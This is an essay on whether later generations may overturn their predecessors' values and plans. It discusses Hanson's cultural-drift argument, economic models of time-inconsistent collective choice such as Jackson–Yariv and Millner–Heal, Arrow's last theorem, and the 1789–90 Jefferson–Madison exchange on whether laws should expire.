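Human nature may also keep values within certain bounds. People of every generation get hungry and tired and need shelter, and a culture that ignored this could not last. These bounds would not make the values within them correct, and they could weaken if genetic technology allowed people to change human nature.

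Institutions such as churches, schools and courts can pull people back towards the founders' values. Founders can do more to create this pull than any other, but they can rely on it least, because later generations will staff the institutions.

It would be hard to tell from history whether any such pull exists. After nine generations, or more than two centuries, the typical distance is 2.1 units with the 10% pull and 3 without it. Chance alone produces larger differences than this, so one history isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

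A value seems to have changed less when we describe it more abstractly, so even the size of a change is open to dispute. In Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, which paraphrases several recorded debates, the economist Robin Hanson asks what would have to survive to preserve the values of someone who loves a particular song. It might be the song, or hip hop, or music, or something complex and difficult that people enjoy and can show skill in. He finds no principle for choosing the level of abstraction.

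### Is large value change normal?

Hanson thinks it is. He argues this mainly in debates about artificial intelligence, saying that people who fear AIs with strange values should expect strange values from their human descendants too. His *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, people may live to see successors with very different values and more power than they do. The third assumption is the boldest. Without it, the same change might still happen, but over many more lifetimes.

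Hanson's opponents often answer that human values have a stable core. In Lantz's paraphrase, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that values people hold as means to something else change a lot, while deeper ones, such as experiencing happiness, do not. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson says they would probably mind, among other things, that we no longer worship their gods, defer to our elders or put family duty before romance. Mowshowitz thinks they held many of these attitudes because prosperity and social order depended on them. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop once he saw that worship brought none.

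In the terms used earlier for usury, Mowshowitz claims that the ancients' values V₁, combined with modern beliefs B₂, would lead to modern conclusions. Hanson answers that most people do not see their attitudes to marriage, war or death as means to anything. He adds that arguments rarely change values, because the world changes and people go along with it. Mowshowitz's explanation may fit much of ancient religion, but people who died for their gods presumably did not see worship as a bargain.

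Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, responds to a similar objection, that human desires are much less pliable than an AI's. He thinks the difference is much smaller, because culture makes people quite pliable too. He seems right that human biology permits a wide range of values, but that doesn't show that it permits every possible value.

### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

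Hanson has also come to fear one kind of cultural change, which he calls drift. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a rough transcript of an interview with him, he defines drift as any change that is caused neither by selection favouring some variants over others nor by a programme that evolved earlier, like the one that makes animals change with the seasons. This is narrower than value drift in general, and he thinks we have no particular reason to expect it to be adaptive, meaning that it helps a culture survive and spread.

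According to Hanson's *Our Big Oops*, selection used to limit cultural drift. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine or disease weakened those that drifted into harmful habits, and their neighbours replaced them. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and their elites into a single culture. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, activists win admiration for changing norms, and cultures rarely die because of peace and wealth. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, and this takes centuries to have an effect.

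*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which summarises a talk he gave in 2024, traces this to an analogy with biology, where he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. Hanson also draws on the history of companies, and told Rutt that most innovation in an industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones, not from companies improving. Managers have money at stake and can fire almost anyone, yet their companies' cultures usually get worse. He reasons that the leaders of a civilisation, who have weaker powers and incentives, will hardly do better. The comparison is suggestive, but a company can fail by losing customers to a rival, and it is much less clear what would count as failure for a civilisation's views on marriage.

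In the model, selection acts as a pull by removing the populations that stray furthest from what lets a culture survive, even if nobody intends this. Hanson in effect claims that this pull has become much weaker while the steps have become larger. He also thinks part of the movement has a direction, since people who no longer face famine and war may be returning to the habits of their foraging ancestors. Human nature would then be moving people away from the values of the farming societies that came later.

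Hanson projects that population and innovation will decline, and that small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, which have doubled every twenty years, will dominate the world in a few centuries. At that rate, they would double fifteen times in three centuries, growing about 33,000-fold. The arithmetic is sound, but the groups would have to maintain their birth rates and retain their members while growing from small minorities into most of humanity.

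Hanson's alarm is compatible with his advice to others to accept change, because he objects to change that leads a culture to die out, not to change itself. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him on how "betrayed and adrift" he feels now that he sees his own culture as broken. To anyone who doesn't mind having maladaptive values, he answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need those descendants to survive.

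This shows that such aims require survival, not that the values best at surviving are good. A founder could welcome about half of the changes that Hanson himself says may come from reverting to forager habits, which include more democracy and leisure and less war and dominance, along with less self-control and lower fertility.

### Should anyone accept the drift?

Vladimir Nesov's *Value Deathism* argues against Hanson's earlier remark that it is acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. Nesov uses "deathism" to mean the tendency to make peace with death, because it seems unavoidable, by deciding that it is unreal or even desirable. He thinks people make the same mistake about changes in their values. Value drift can be bad even if we can't prevent it. Future people with different values will shape the future by those values,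 so by ours it will be worse than it could have been. Gradual change only makes the loss feel normal, just as Gandhi would still end up a murderer if he took a hundred weak pills instead of one strong one.

Several commenters objected that a future that looks worse by the old values may look better by the new ones, and that Nesov had no neutral ground for preferring the old. But Nesov doesn't need neutral ground, because Gandhi has a reason to refuse the strong pill even though the murderer it creates would be glad he took it. Hanson also appeals to fairness. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says that our ancestors took the same risk by letting us exist, and asks why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we do. As with Harman's young mother, though, being glad of a change afterwards doesn't show that anyone had a reason to want it beforehand.

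Fairness is a stronger objection to the means of preventing value change. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about AI, Hanson uses the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would stop unwanted value change by controlling everything that affects values. He doubts that this is feasible and fears the concentration of power it would require. He also notes that most people are revolted by the idea of children indoctrinated too thoroughly to question what they learned, but he admits that the approach deserves consideration. Nesov could accept all of this and still call the drift a loss, since preventing a loss can do more harm than the loss itself.

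Hanson prefers to rely on rules. In a talk summarised in the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, he says that people keep the peace mostly through norms and laws rather than shared values. This is good advice for generations that are alive together, but it helps founders less if they care what happens after they die, because later generations can change the laws.

Another difficulty for Nesov is where to stop. In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the idea that if someone pursues even slightly different values with enough power, the resulting future will be worthless. Two moral outlooks can agree about familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor, but recommend very different worlds when taken to extremes. Someone who took this seriously enough could not trust other people, or even herself after reading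 a book or falling in love. In the model, her tolerance would be zero, and she would reject her own children's generation. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks one could avoid it by showing that people's values would converge on reflection, but he calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Some of Nesov's critics would say that he has misdescribed what they value. One of them, commenting on *Value Deathism*, wants future decisions to be made by people who have seen what the future is like and thought about it. For someone who wants this, later changes of mind can fulfil present values. Nesov's defenders can agree when people change their minds because they have learned how to achieve what they already wanted, but they would not accept every later change, and Gandhi shouldn't either. The commenter's trust in later generations is reasonable only if they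 have learned something and haven't just grown used to what they found.

Another commenter says his values are better than his ancestors' because he has better information. They disapproved of lending at interest, and he believes they would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy.

History would seem to improve even if it were a random walk. In the model without a pull, the present generation is typically five units away from its ancestors 25 generations back, three units from those nine back, and one unit from its parents. To people looking back, every earlier age therefore seems to have been moving towards them, even though each step was random.

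Defenders of later values can point to more than the direction in which values changed. They can name the new fact behind the change, as the commenter does for usury, and explain why it should have mattered to people who held the old view. Hanson warned Rutt that the winners of a fight over values always have a story about why everyone should be pleased with the result. The story is more convincing if it appeals to something the losers also cared about. People abandoned the case against usury partly for reasons its defenders could recognise, but Hanson's ancients would need a reason to stop honouring their gods and elders, and better information about the economy would probably not be enough.

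## Groups with unequal patience: plans reversed although no one's values change

In the cases so far, plans or conclusions were at risk because someone's values might change, but a later generation can also overturn an earlier one's plan when both have the same values and agree about the facts. The economists Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied the simplest case, in which each generation cares about all its descendants but more about itself.

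In their model, generations follow one another without overlapping. Generation t judges a plan by

u(c_t) + β Σ δ^k u(c_{t+k}), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here c_t is what generation t consumes, and u is the satisfaction this brings. The discount factor δ reduces the weight of consumption a little more with each further generation. The factor β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of all later generations by the same proportion.

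Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, and let satisfaction equal the number of units consumed. Generation 1 can set aside either 2 units for generation 2 or 3 units for generation 3. It values the first option at 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the second at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses the second. When generation 2 comes to power, it can still switch. It values its own 2 units at 2 and its successors' 3 units at 1.5, so it does. Both generations use the same formula, but they disagree because each gives full weight to "our own consumption", which refers to different people for each generation.

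The conflict disappears if β is 1, which Phelps and Pollak called perfect altruism. A lower β sounds selfish, but a fairly generous attitude can produce it. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, consider people who care about their descendants' total wellbeing, including the part of it that comes from caring about descendants of their own. Suppose each generation gives its children's total wellbeing a weight of 1/2 and its grandchildren's a weight of 1/4. With three generations, whose satisfaction from their own consumption is f₁, f₂ and f₃, total wellbeing is

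U₃ = f₃
U₂ = f₂ + ½U₃ = f₂ + ½f₃
U₁ = f₁ + ½U₂ + ¼U₃ = f₁ + ½f₂ + ½f₃

The grandchildren count twice in U₁, once directly and once through their parents' concern for them, so they get the same weight as the children. This is Phelps and Pollak's formula with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Fels and Zeckhauser prove that people who look ahead in this way cannot reach perfect altruism, whatever weights they choose.

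Foresight does not remove the conflict either. Suppose the three generations share a stock of 12 units that doesn't grow, and satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, so that extra units matter less to people who already have many. With β and δ as before, generation 1 would like the three to consume 6, 3 and 3. But if it leaves 6 units, generation 2 will consume 4 and leave 2. Even if generation 1 foresees this, it still does best by consuming 6, so the outcome is 6, 4 and 2. All three generations would prefer 5.5, 4 and 2.5. Generation 1 can't achieve this by saving another half unit, because generation 2 would consume two thirds of it.

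A binding rule could help everyone here, including the generation it binds. Fels and Zeckhauser make a related argument for respecting the dead. If people ignore what past generations wanted for the future, they can't expect their own wishes to count later, so every generation might gain from a reliable custom of honouring such wishes. This is a better argument for deferring to ancestors than gratitude alone, but it applies only to arrangements that also benefit later generations.

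Real generations overlap, and this can reverse the conflict. In *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement*, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2014) assume that parents care about their children, that the young do not care about their parents' consumption, and that each government adds up the wellbeing of the people alive. With a discount factor of 0.8 and equal weight on young and old, the government gives the consumption of today's old a weight of 1, that of the next period's old 1.8, and that of the old one period later 1.44. It therefore plans to favour the next period's old over those who come after them. The next government, calculating in the same way from its own date, gives its own old a weight of 1 and their successors 1.8, which reverses the order.

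Each government in this model wants to put off consumption that its predecessor had planned. The present government may therefore try to commit its successors to saving less, which would leave later generations poorer. Binding rules recommended for the sake of the future could have this effect, because the present generation will write them.

### Consistency, invariance and stationarity

The same trouble can arise within a lasting group whose members share a decision. To describe it, Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish three properties that economists often run together. Let (a, c) be a plan that provides a in the first period and then continues with c. Leaving aside what the group has already consumed, its ranking of plans is

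- time-consistent if it ranks (a, c) above (a, c′) today exactly when it will rank c above c′ tomorrow;
- time-invariant if it ranks c above c′ as plans starting today exactly when it will rank c above c′ as plans starting tomorrow;
- stationary if it ranks (a, c) above (a, c′) today exactly when it ranks c above c′ today.

A time-consistent group choosing between £10 on day 100 and £15 on day 101 gives the same answer today as it will on day 100. A time-invariant group choosing between £10 now and £15 tomorrow gives the same answer whenever it is asked. Stationarity concerns only today's judgements. If a stationary group prefers £10 now to £15 tomorrow, it must also prefer £10 on day 100 to £15 on day 101.

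Any two of these properties imply the third, as the economist Yoram Halevy observed in 2015. Suppose a group is stationary and time-invariant. Because it is stationary, it now ranks £10 on day 100 against £15 on day 101 the same way it ranks £10 today against £15 tomorrow. Because it is time-invariant, on day 100 it will still rank £10 that day against £15 the next day in the same way. Its ranking of the two payments does not change between now and day 100, so the group is also time-consistent.

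Phelps and Pollak's generations are time-invariant, because they all use the same formula, but they are not time-consistent. A single person who applies a constant discount factor to each period of delay has all three properties, but a group of such people may not.

### Two blocs and one decision

Suppose a group has two blocs with equal weight. The patient bloc has a discount factor of 0.9, so a unit one period away is worth 0.9 of a unit now. The impatient bloc has a discount factor of 0.5. The group must choose for everyone between 1 unit now and 1.3 units one period later. The patient bloc values waiting at 1.17 and the impatient bloc at 0.65. The average, 0.91, is less than 1, so the group takes the 1 unit now.

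Now let it make the same choice ten periods ahead:

1 unit in period 10 = (0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰)/2 ≈ 0.175
1.3 units in period 11 = 1.3 × (0.9¹¹ + 0.5¹¹)/2 ≈ 0.204

It plans to wait. But if the blocs still have equal weight when period 10 arrives, they will again compare 1 with 0.91 and take the 1 unit.

The patient bloc wants to wait throughout and the impatient bloc does not, but how much each has at stake changes over time. From ten periods away, the patient bloc values a unit at about 0.35 and the impatient bloc at about 0.001, so the impatient bloc barely affects the sum. As the date approaches, the impatient bloc values the unit more, until the sum no longer favours waiting.

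Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that no reasonable alternative to averaging utilities avoids the problem. Their theorem covers groups whose members have different but constant discount factors and all receive the same stream of consumption. The group uses a smooth utility function that respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one stream above another whenever every member does. If this function is also time-consistent in their sense, it must be dictatorial, which means that it matches one member's preferences and ignores everyone whose discount factor differs from that member's.

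The proof starts from a result by Tjalling Koopmans, who showed in 1960 that a well-behaved ranking with the consistency Jackson and Yariv require must use one constant discount factor. The group's factor must lie within the range of its members' factors, because a higher one would sometimes make the group choose a delay that every member opposes, and a lower one would sometimes make it reject a delay that every member wants. The harder case is a compromise within that range, for which Jackson and Yariv use three members with discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1. In the following version of their example, the numbers in each plan are units consumed in three successive periods, and each cell shows what the plan is worth to a member.

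| Plan | Factor 0 | Factor 1/2 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Leave out the middle member for a moment, and suppose that the other two compromise on a factor of 1/2. Both prefer B to A. The impatient one likes the extra unit at the start, and the patient one likes the larger total. But the compromise factor ranks A above B. If d is the discount factor, the gain from switching from A to B is

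1 − 6d + 6d²

which is 1 when d is 0 or 1, and −0.5 when d is 1/2. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a pair of plans against any compromise factor. The group must therefore adopt some member's discount factor, and by a similar argument it must adopt that member's way of valuing consumption within each period too.

When the middle member is included again, voting fails too. B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The paper's published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), reports that non-dictatorial voting methods in general have the same problem. The result depends on a wide choice of consumption streams, so a group that limits what its members can propose may avoid the cycles.

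The dictator in the theorem may have no power. The group's ranking merely coincides with hers, and a group with different preferences could have a different dictator. The theorem also requires more than two periods. Jackson and Yariv note that a group can safely use the average discount factor if it only compares single deliveries on different dates. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) offers a solution for single rewards whose arrival date is uncertain. Each member names the fixed delay she would find just as good as the uncertain one, and the group averages these delays. Adding a year to every possible arrival date adds a year to each member's answer, so delaying two options by the same amount does not change their order. The method does not cover decisions that affect many periods, as most public decisions do.

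### Letting the weights shift

Millner and Heal accept Jackson and Yariv's mathematics but not the conclusion that shared decisions must be time-inconsistent. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors cannot have stationary preferences, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance, but it can choose which.

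To keep its plans, it must change its members' weights as time passes. If bloc i starts with weight w_i and has discount factor δ_i, its weight in period τ must be

w_i δ_i^τ / Σ_j w_j δ_j^τ

Each bloc begins with half the weight. The patient bloc's share rises to 64% after one period, 76% after two and 99.7% by period 10. The group then values waiting at about 1.17 rather than 0.91 and carries out its original plan.

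Millner and Heal show that the shifting weights are equivalent to giving each member's lifetime satisfaction a constant weight, with everything discounted back to the date when the group began. On this interpretation, nobody loses influence, because the impatient bloc had most of its stake in the early periods. This offers a reply to the objection that consistency is unfair to the impatient bloc, which seems to lose almost all its influence without having changed its mind or broken any agreement.

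Millner and Heal defend the idea with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends freely for ten years while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner would then ignore the past and take some of Bertha's savings to make the shares equal again. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha, and a time-consistent planner would leave the shares alone.

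Shifting weights can also arise without a planner. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) models people who jointly own productive capital but can consume different amounts. An efficient arrangement gives the impatient more at first and the patient more later, and the weights it implies change just as Millner and Heal require.

But the two blocs cannot trade like this, because they always receive the same thing. The impatient bloc gets its way in period 0, but if few important choices come up early, it gets very little in return for its later influence. In period 10, it wants immediate consumption as much as it ever did, and it may well ask why an agreement made ten periods ago should leave it with 0.3% of the say. Shifting the weights makes a consistent plan possible, but the group still has to hold its members to the original terms. Weighting the selves within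 one life, as Pettigrew does for the modern nobleman, raises the same question about which date the weights should start from.

The evidence on what real groups do is mixed. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to act as "social planners" for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias (they were less patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones), and under 2% were time-consistent. Their earlier working paper describes a design that controlled each recipient's patience with coloured tokens, which stood for different periods and were worth different amounts to different recipients.

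Millner and Heal object that the planners made each choice only once. For example, they chose between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second, and between 105 in the second and 160 in the third. Different answers to these questions show that a planner is not stationary, but to test time consistency the experimenters would have had to let the first period pass and then ask again. Millner and Heal also reinterpret a 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, which found that constant weights fitted households' behaviour badly and shifting weights fitted it much better. Adams and colleagues took this as evidence of inconsistency. Millner and Heal think it shows families keeping track of what each member has already had, which is plausible for people who live together and remember past spending.

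### When a different group decides each time

Successive generations have less reason to keep such accounts. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a country discovers an oil field large enough to last for generations. Some citizens want to use the oil quickly, while others want to leave more for their descendants. Each generation weighs the opinions of the people then alive. If the mix of opinions stays the same, so does the rule for deciding how much to extract, and Millner and Heal think time invariance is a reasonable assumption here. The dead and the unborn affect the decision only to the extent that living people care about them.

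They are describing what generations will probably do, without claiming that it is right. In principle, a country could count everyone's lifetime wellbeing, whenever they were born, and keep to one consistent plan. But the living would then have to set aside their own opinions about how much future people matter.

In *Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018), a new committee decides each period how much of a public asset to consume. Members disagree about how patient to be, and the spread of opinion is the same in every committee. Each committee would like its successors to give more weight to the patient members' views, but each successor goes back to the original weights. The committees foresee this and adjust their own consumption, and the result is inefficient by every committee's standards.

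Suppose three equally weighted members favour discount rates of 1%, 3% and 5% a year, and satisfaction is again logarithmic. The committees then behave like one person with a discount rate equal to the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/0.01 + 1/0.03 + 1/0.05) ≈ 0.0196, or about 2%

If they instead held a majority vote on each period's consumption, they would follow the plan of the median member, whose rate is 3%. Millner and Heal prove that a majority always prefers the outcome of voting. Using a survey of economists' recommended rates, they find that voting often produces a higher sum of everyone's utilities as well. This is consistent with the voting cycles, because each committee votes only on how much to consume now, not on whole plans.

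So in this model, generations conflict partly because of how each one reaches a compromise. A decision rule that gives less weight to the strength of people's preferences can leave most members more satisfied, although those at the extremes may not be.

### Arrow's last theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow began his career with a theorem that individual preferences cannot be combined in a reasonable way. In the last week of his life, aged 95, he proposed another theorem, about environmental policy. *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (Milgrom, 2024) completes the formal statement and the proof.

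The theorem concerns a finite number of agents, whom Milgrom suggests we think of as dynasties that care about their living and future members. In each period, society observes the state of the environment and acts, and the action affects the chances of what the next state will be. The theorem assumes that

1. all the agents have different discount factors;
2. whatever society does, every state has some chance of following every other;
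3. society's policy depends only on the current state, and not on the date or on what happened before;
4. the policy is efficient in every state, meaning that no alternative would be better for some agents and worse for none.

It follows that the policy must be one that some single agent likes best, whatever the state.

The two blocs help to explain why. Suppose an efficient policy gives them equal weight at the start. Efficiency over time requires the patient bloc's weight to grow to 64%, then 76%, and eventually almost 100%. But the policy cannot depend on the date, so the actions that are best with equal weights must also be best with all the later weights. As the patient bloc's weight approaches 100%, those actions must be best for that bloc alone, which means the apparent compromise was its favourite policy from the beginning.

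Milgrom takes this to mean that no policy that meets these conditions can be an efficient compromise between agents with different time preferences. As in Jackson and Yariv's theorem, which agent gets her way may depend on the agents' preferences, so the result is weaker in this respect than Arrow's first theorem, in which the same person's preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

The second assumption is strong for environmental policy. It means that the date cannot be inferred from the state of the world. Milgrom notes that if no state could ever recur, an efficient policy could favour the less patient early on and the more patient later. Some environmental changes, such as the extinction of a species, are irreversible, so the state of the world does contain some information about the past.

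Arrow left the date out, however, because he believed it should be irrelevant to environmental policy beginning today. Millner and Heal offer time invariance mainly as a guess about how generations will behave, but Arrow treated something close to it as a requirement. The requirement has some appeal, since people alive now may wonder why they should count for less because of the starting date somebody else chose. But the theorem shows that if generations must ignore the date and the past, they cannot honour a bargain that favours the impatient first and the patient later.

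A more recent paper on automated planning, *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), supports this by showing that when parties have different discount factors, strategies without memory cannot always achieve the greatest combined welfare. People who want to keep such a bargain across generations need records of it and successors who think the records matter.

### From patience to moral conclusions

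In these models, everyone's values stay fixed and people differ only in how patient they are. The models prove that a group can reverse its plans without anyone changing their mind, but not that moral reflection must lead to reversals.

Patience can be a moral view. The members of Millner and Heal's committees hold ethical opinions about how much the wellbeing of future people should count, and the theorems apply directly to questions of this kind. Favouring one's own generation may also have a moral defence. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Mogensen considers whether people may give more weight to nearer generations, just as they may favour their relatives. He finds several limitations in the idea, but argues that they largely disappear when the decision concerns the global community as a whole.

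If such partiality is justified, both of Phelps and Pollak's generations may be acting as they should. They agree that each generation may put itself first, and neither has made a mistake about the facts or about morality, but they can't both get what they want. The puzzle in the first section depended on the assumption that a well-founded conclusion has authority over everyone who faces the same question. Here the generations face different questions, because "ourselves" in "How much may we keep for ourselves?" refers to whichever generation is asking.

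This also reveals a gap in the test proposed earlier for usury, in which we work out what an earlier generation would have concluded from its own values and its successors' beliefs. Generations 1 and 2 have the same values and beliefs but still reach opposite verdicts. When a principle refers to "us" or "now", the test also has to specify who is applying it and when.

Most of the moral conclusions discussed so far contain no such reference. The bishops of 1908 did not think contraception would be less wrong for the next generation than for their own. Someone who condemns slavery does not usually condemn it less because it will happen in a hundred years. Differences in patience give us no reason to expect people to reverse these judgements, though they may explain why a generation keeps postponing the sacrifices its judgements require.

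People's discount factors can also change, because members of a group can argue about how much the future matters and some may persuade others. Jackson and Yariv point out that if everyone has the same discount factor, the group can be time-consistent and respect unanimity without a dictator, even if its members still disagree about what is worth consuming.

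## Jefferson and Madison: whether laws should expire with the generation that made them

Thomas Jefferson denied that any generation has the right to make its plans last by setting rules that its successors cannot easily change. In September 1789 he was the American minister in Paris, where a revolutionary assembly was writing a constitution. His own country's constitution had been in force for six months. He wrote to his friend James Madison, a leading member of the new Congress, that nobody on either side of the Atlantic seemed to have asked whether one generation has the right to bind another.

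Jefferson overstated how new his ideas were. The historian Herbert Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls much of the letter commonplace, since writers on natural law had long insisted that the earth is a common stock for people to live on. But Jefferson drew unusually exact conclusions from that principle.

### From land to laws

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson starts from the premise, which he considers self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy what it produces without damaging it for others.

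Jefferson reasons that when a man dies, his land goes back to society. If his children or creditors then receive it, they do so under a law society has made, not by natural right. So the man has no natural right to burden the land with debts that outlast him. If he had, he could spend the land's income for several generations in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead. The same limit applies to all members of a society together, because a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

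Heirs do commonly have to pay their father's debts out of his estate. Jefferson replies that society adopted this rule for convenience, and could do so because it has authority over its members. But he argues that no such authority governs two successive generations, which are like two independent nations with only the law of nature between them.

To work out how long a generation can bind itself, Jefferson first imagines that its members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. In reality people come of age and die all the time, so he looks for the point at which most of the adults who made a decision have died. He calculates from a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon that a society with 23,994 births a year would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of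 these adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounds up to 19 years.

Jefferson concludes that no nation can validly contract a debt for longer than 19 years. He imagines that the French of an earlier reign had borrowed from Genoa, spent the money on eating and drinking, and agreed to pay nothing for 19 years and then 12.5% a year forever. These terms are plausible, because at 5% compound interest a debt grows about two and a half times in 19 years, and a year's interest on it is then roughly 12.5% of the original loan. But the people who spent the money would repay none of it, and Jefferson thinks their successors would owe nothing. He adds that if lenders knew this they would lend less, which would make wars harder to finance.

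Jefferson then extends the argument to laws. He says the living are masters of their own persons as well as of the earth, and government deals only with persons and property. He concludes that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

Jefferson says the next generation's power to repeal laws would be as good as an expiry date only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A bad law may therefore survive long after most people have turned against it.

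Jefferson calculated that most of the adults alive when a law passes will have died after 19 years, but the law's supporters may lose their majority much sooner. In his imaginary society, 10,675 people come of age each year, about 3% of all adults. If a law passed by 55% to 45%, and deaths were spread evenly between the two sides, its original supporters would be a minority of living adults after about three years. Newcomers may support the law too, but if we can presume their support for 19 years, it isn't obvious why we must stop presuming it after that.

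The term also depends on how long people live. If everyone who reached 21 died at 80, and the population was steady, half the adults alive at any time would be dead 29 and a half years later. This is closer to the 35 years that Ireland kept the abortion clause it adopted in 1983.

### Madison's reply

Madison answered Jefferson's letter on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but objected to nearly every use of it. He divided a society's acts into constitutions, ordinary laws, and laws containing a commitment the legislature cannot revoke, such as a public debt.

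Madison's objections about constitutions are practical. People feel attached to an old government because it is old, and he thought that even the most rational government might need this help. A constitution that expired every 19 years would never acquire it. Each revision would also stir up factions that might not otherwise have formed, and if they failed to agree in time, the country would have no government at all. The first objection is awkward for anyone who thinks reflection gives a rule its authority, because Madison wants citizens to keep their constitution partly out of habit, whether or not they would endorse it.

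Madison thinks Jefferson's theory itself fails for debts. If nature gives the earth to the living, it gives them the earth only in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements have an obligation that they can meet only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. Some debts also benefit later generations as much as the one that borrows. A country that borrows to repel a conqueror spares its descendants from conquest, and Madison thinks America's own debt, most of it from the War of Independence, might mainly benefit posterity. He argues that what the living owe should not exceed what the dead have advanced to them, but admits few national debts would pass this test.

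This seems right about debts, but it gives much weaker support to old laws. We can at least try to compare the size of a debt with the value of a harbour. If a generation builds a harbour and also prohibits contraception, its successors may owe something for the harbour, but they have not agreed to accept the prohibition in return.

Ordinary laws raise a different problem, because most property rights depend on them. If they all lapsed on a known date, those who wanted to restore the old property titles would fight those who wanted to redistribute property. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to work for the long term. The shrewd and enterprising would gain an advantage.

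Madison also argues that the obstacles Jefferson complains of, which prevent a majority from repealing a bad law, would prevent it from renewing a good one. Under Jefferson's scheme, a faction too weak to abolish a law could end it by blocking its renewal. Every law must either continue or lapse when nobody acts, so no arrangement removes both Jefferson's fear that laws will outlive their support and Madison's fear that they will lapse while they still have it. It may be sensible to set expiry dates for some laws, such as those granting emergency powers, but not for others, such as those governing titles to land.

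#### Silence as consent

Madison sees no solution except the traditional doctrine of tacit assent, under which people who do not object to established laws are presumed to accept them. He argues that Jefferson needs this doctrine too, because Jefferson assumes that a majority can bind a minority for 19 years. Madison thinks majority rule comes from an agreement people made for convenience, not from the law of nature. Strictly, everyone has to accept majority rule before it can bind them, and people who come of age the year after a law passes have accepted nothing. Unless their silence counts as assent, society must either get express consent from each of them or pass all its laws again, unanimously, whenever somebody turns 21.

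This is the hardest argument in the exchange for Jefferson to answer on his own terms. He could reply that majority rule is natural, but he would then have to explain why a newcomer must obey a living majority he never joined and not a dead one. Jefferson could say that the newcomer can hope to persuade or outvote the living, but this is also true under an old law if repeal is really possible, and he and Madison disagreed about whether it was.

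David Hume had attacked the idea of tacit consent some forty years earlier in *Of the Original Contract*. He pointed out that people consent by staying silent only if they believe they have a choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages cannot really choose to leave his country. Hume argued that saying such a peasant consents by staying is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

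Hume was writing about emigration, but his objection also applies to repeal. If Jefferson is right about factions and bribery, the survival of an old law is weak evidence that people accept it. Silence is better evidence of assent when dissent is easy and likely to have some effect. So under Madison's doctrine, founders who want to claim their successors' consent have a reason to make their laws easier to change.

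Madison did not reject Jefferson's principle altogether. He wanted Congress to announce it, to remind the living not to impose unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors, but he had little hope that it would.

### Generations that overlap

In the same essay, Hume imagines human generations replacing each other all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do. Each new generation might then choose its government without any regard for its ancestors' laws. But because people are born and die every hour, Hume thinks that stability requires newcomers to conform to the established constitution and roughly follow their fathers' path.

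Jefferson's use of mortality tables partly answers the problem of overlapping generations, because it sets a fixed term for laws. But any fixed date treats people unequally. Someone who turns 21 just before the laws come up for renewal can vote on them at once, while someone who turns 21 just after has to wait until he is 40. Overlap also weakens the comparison between generations and independent nations, because half the adults in Jefferson's society would still be alive 19 years later, and two nations do not usually share that many citizens.

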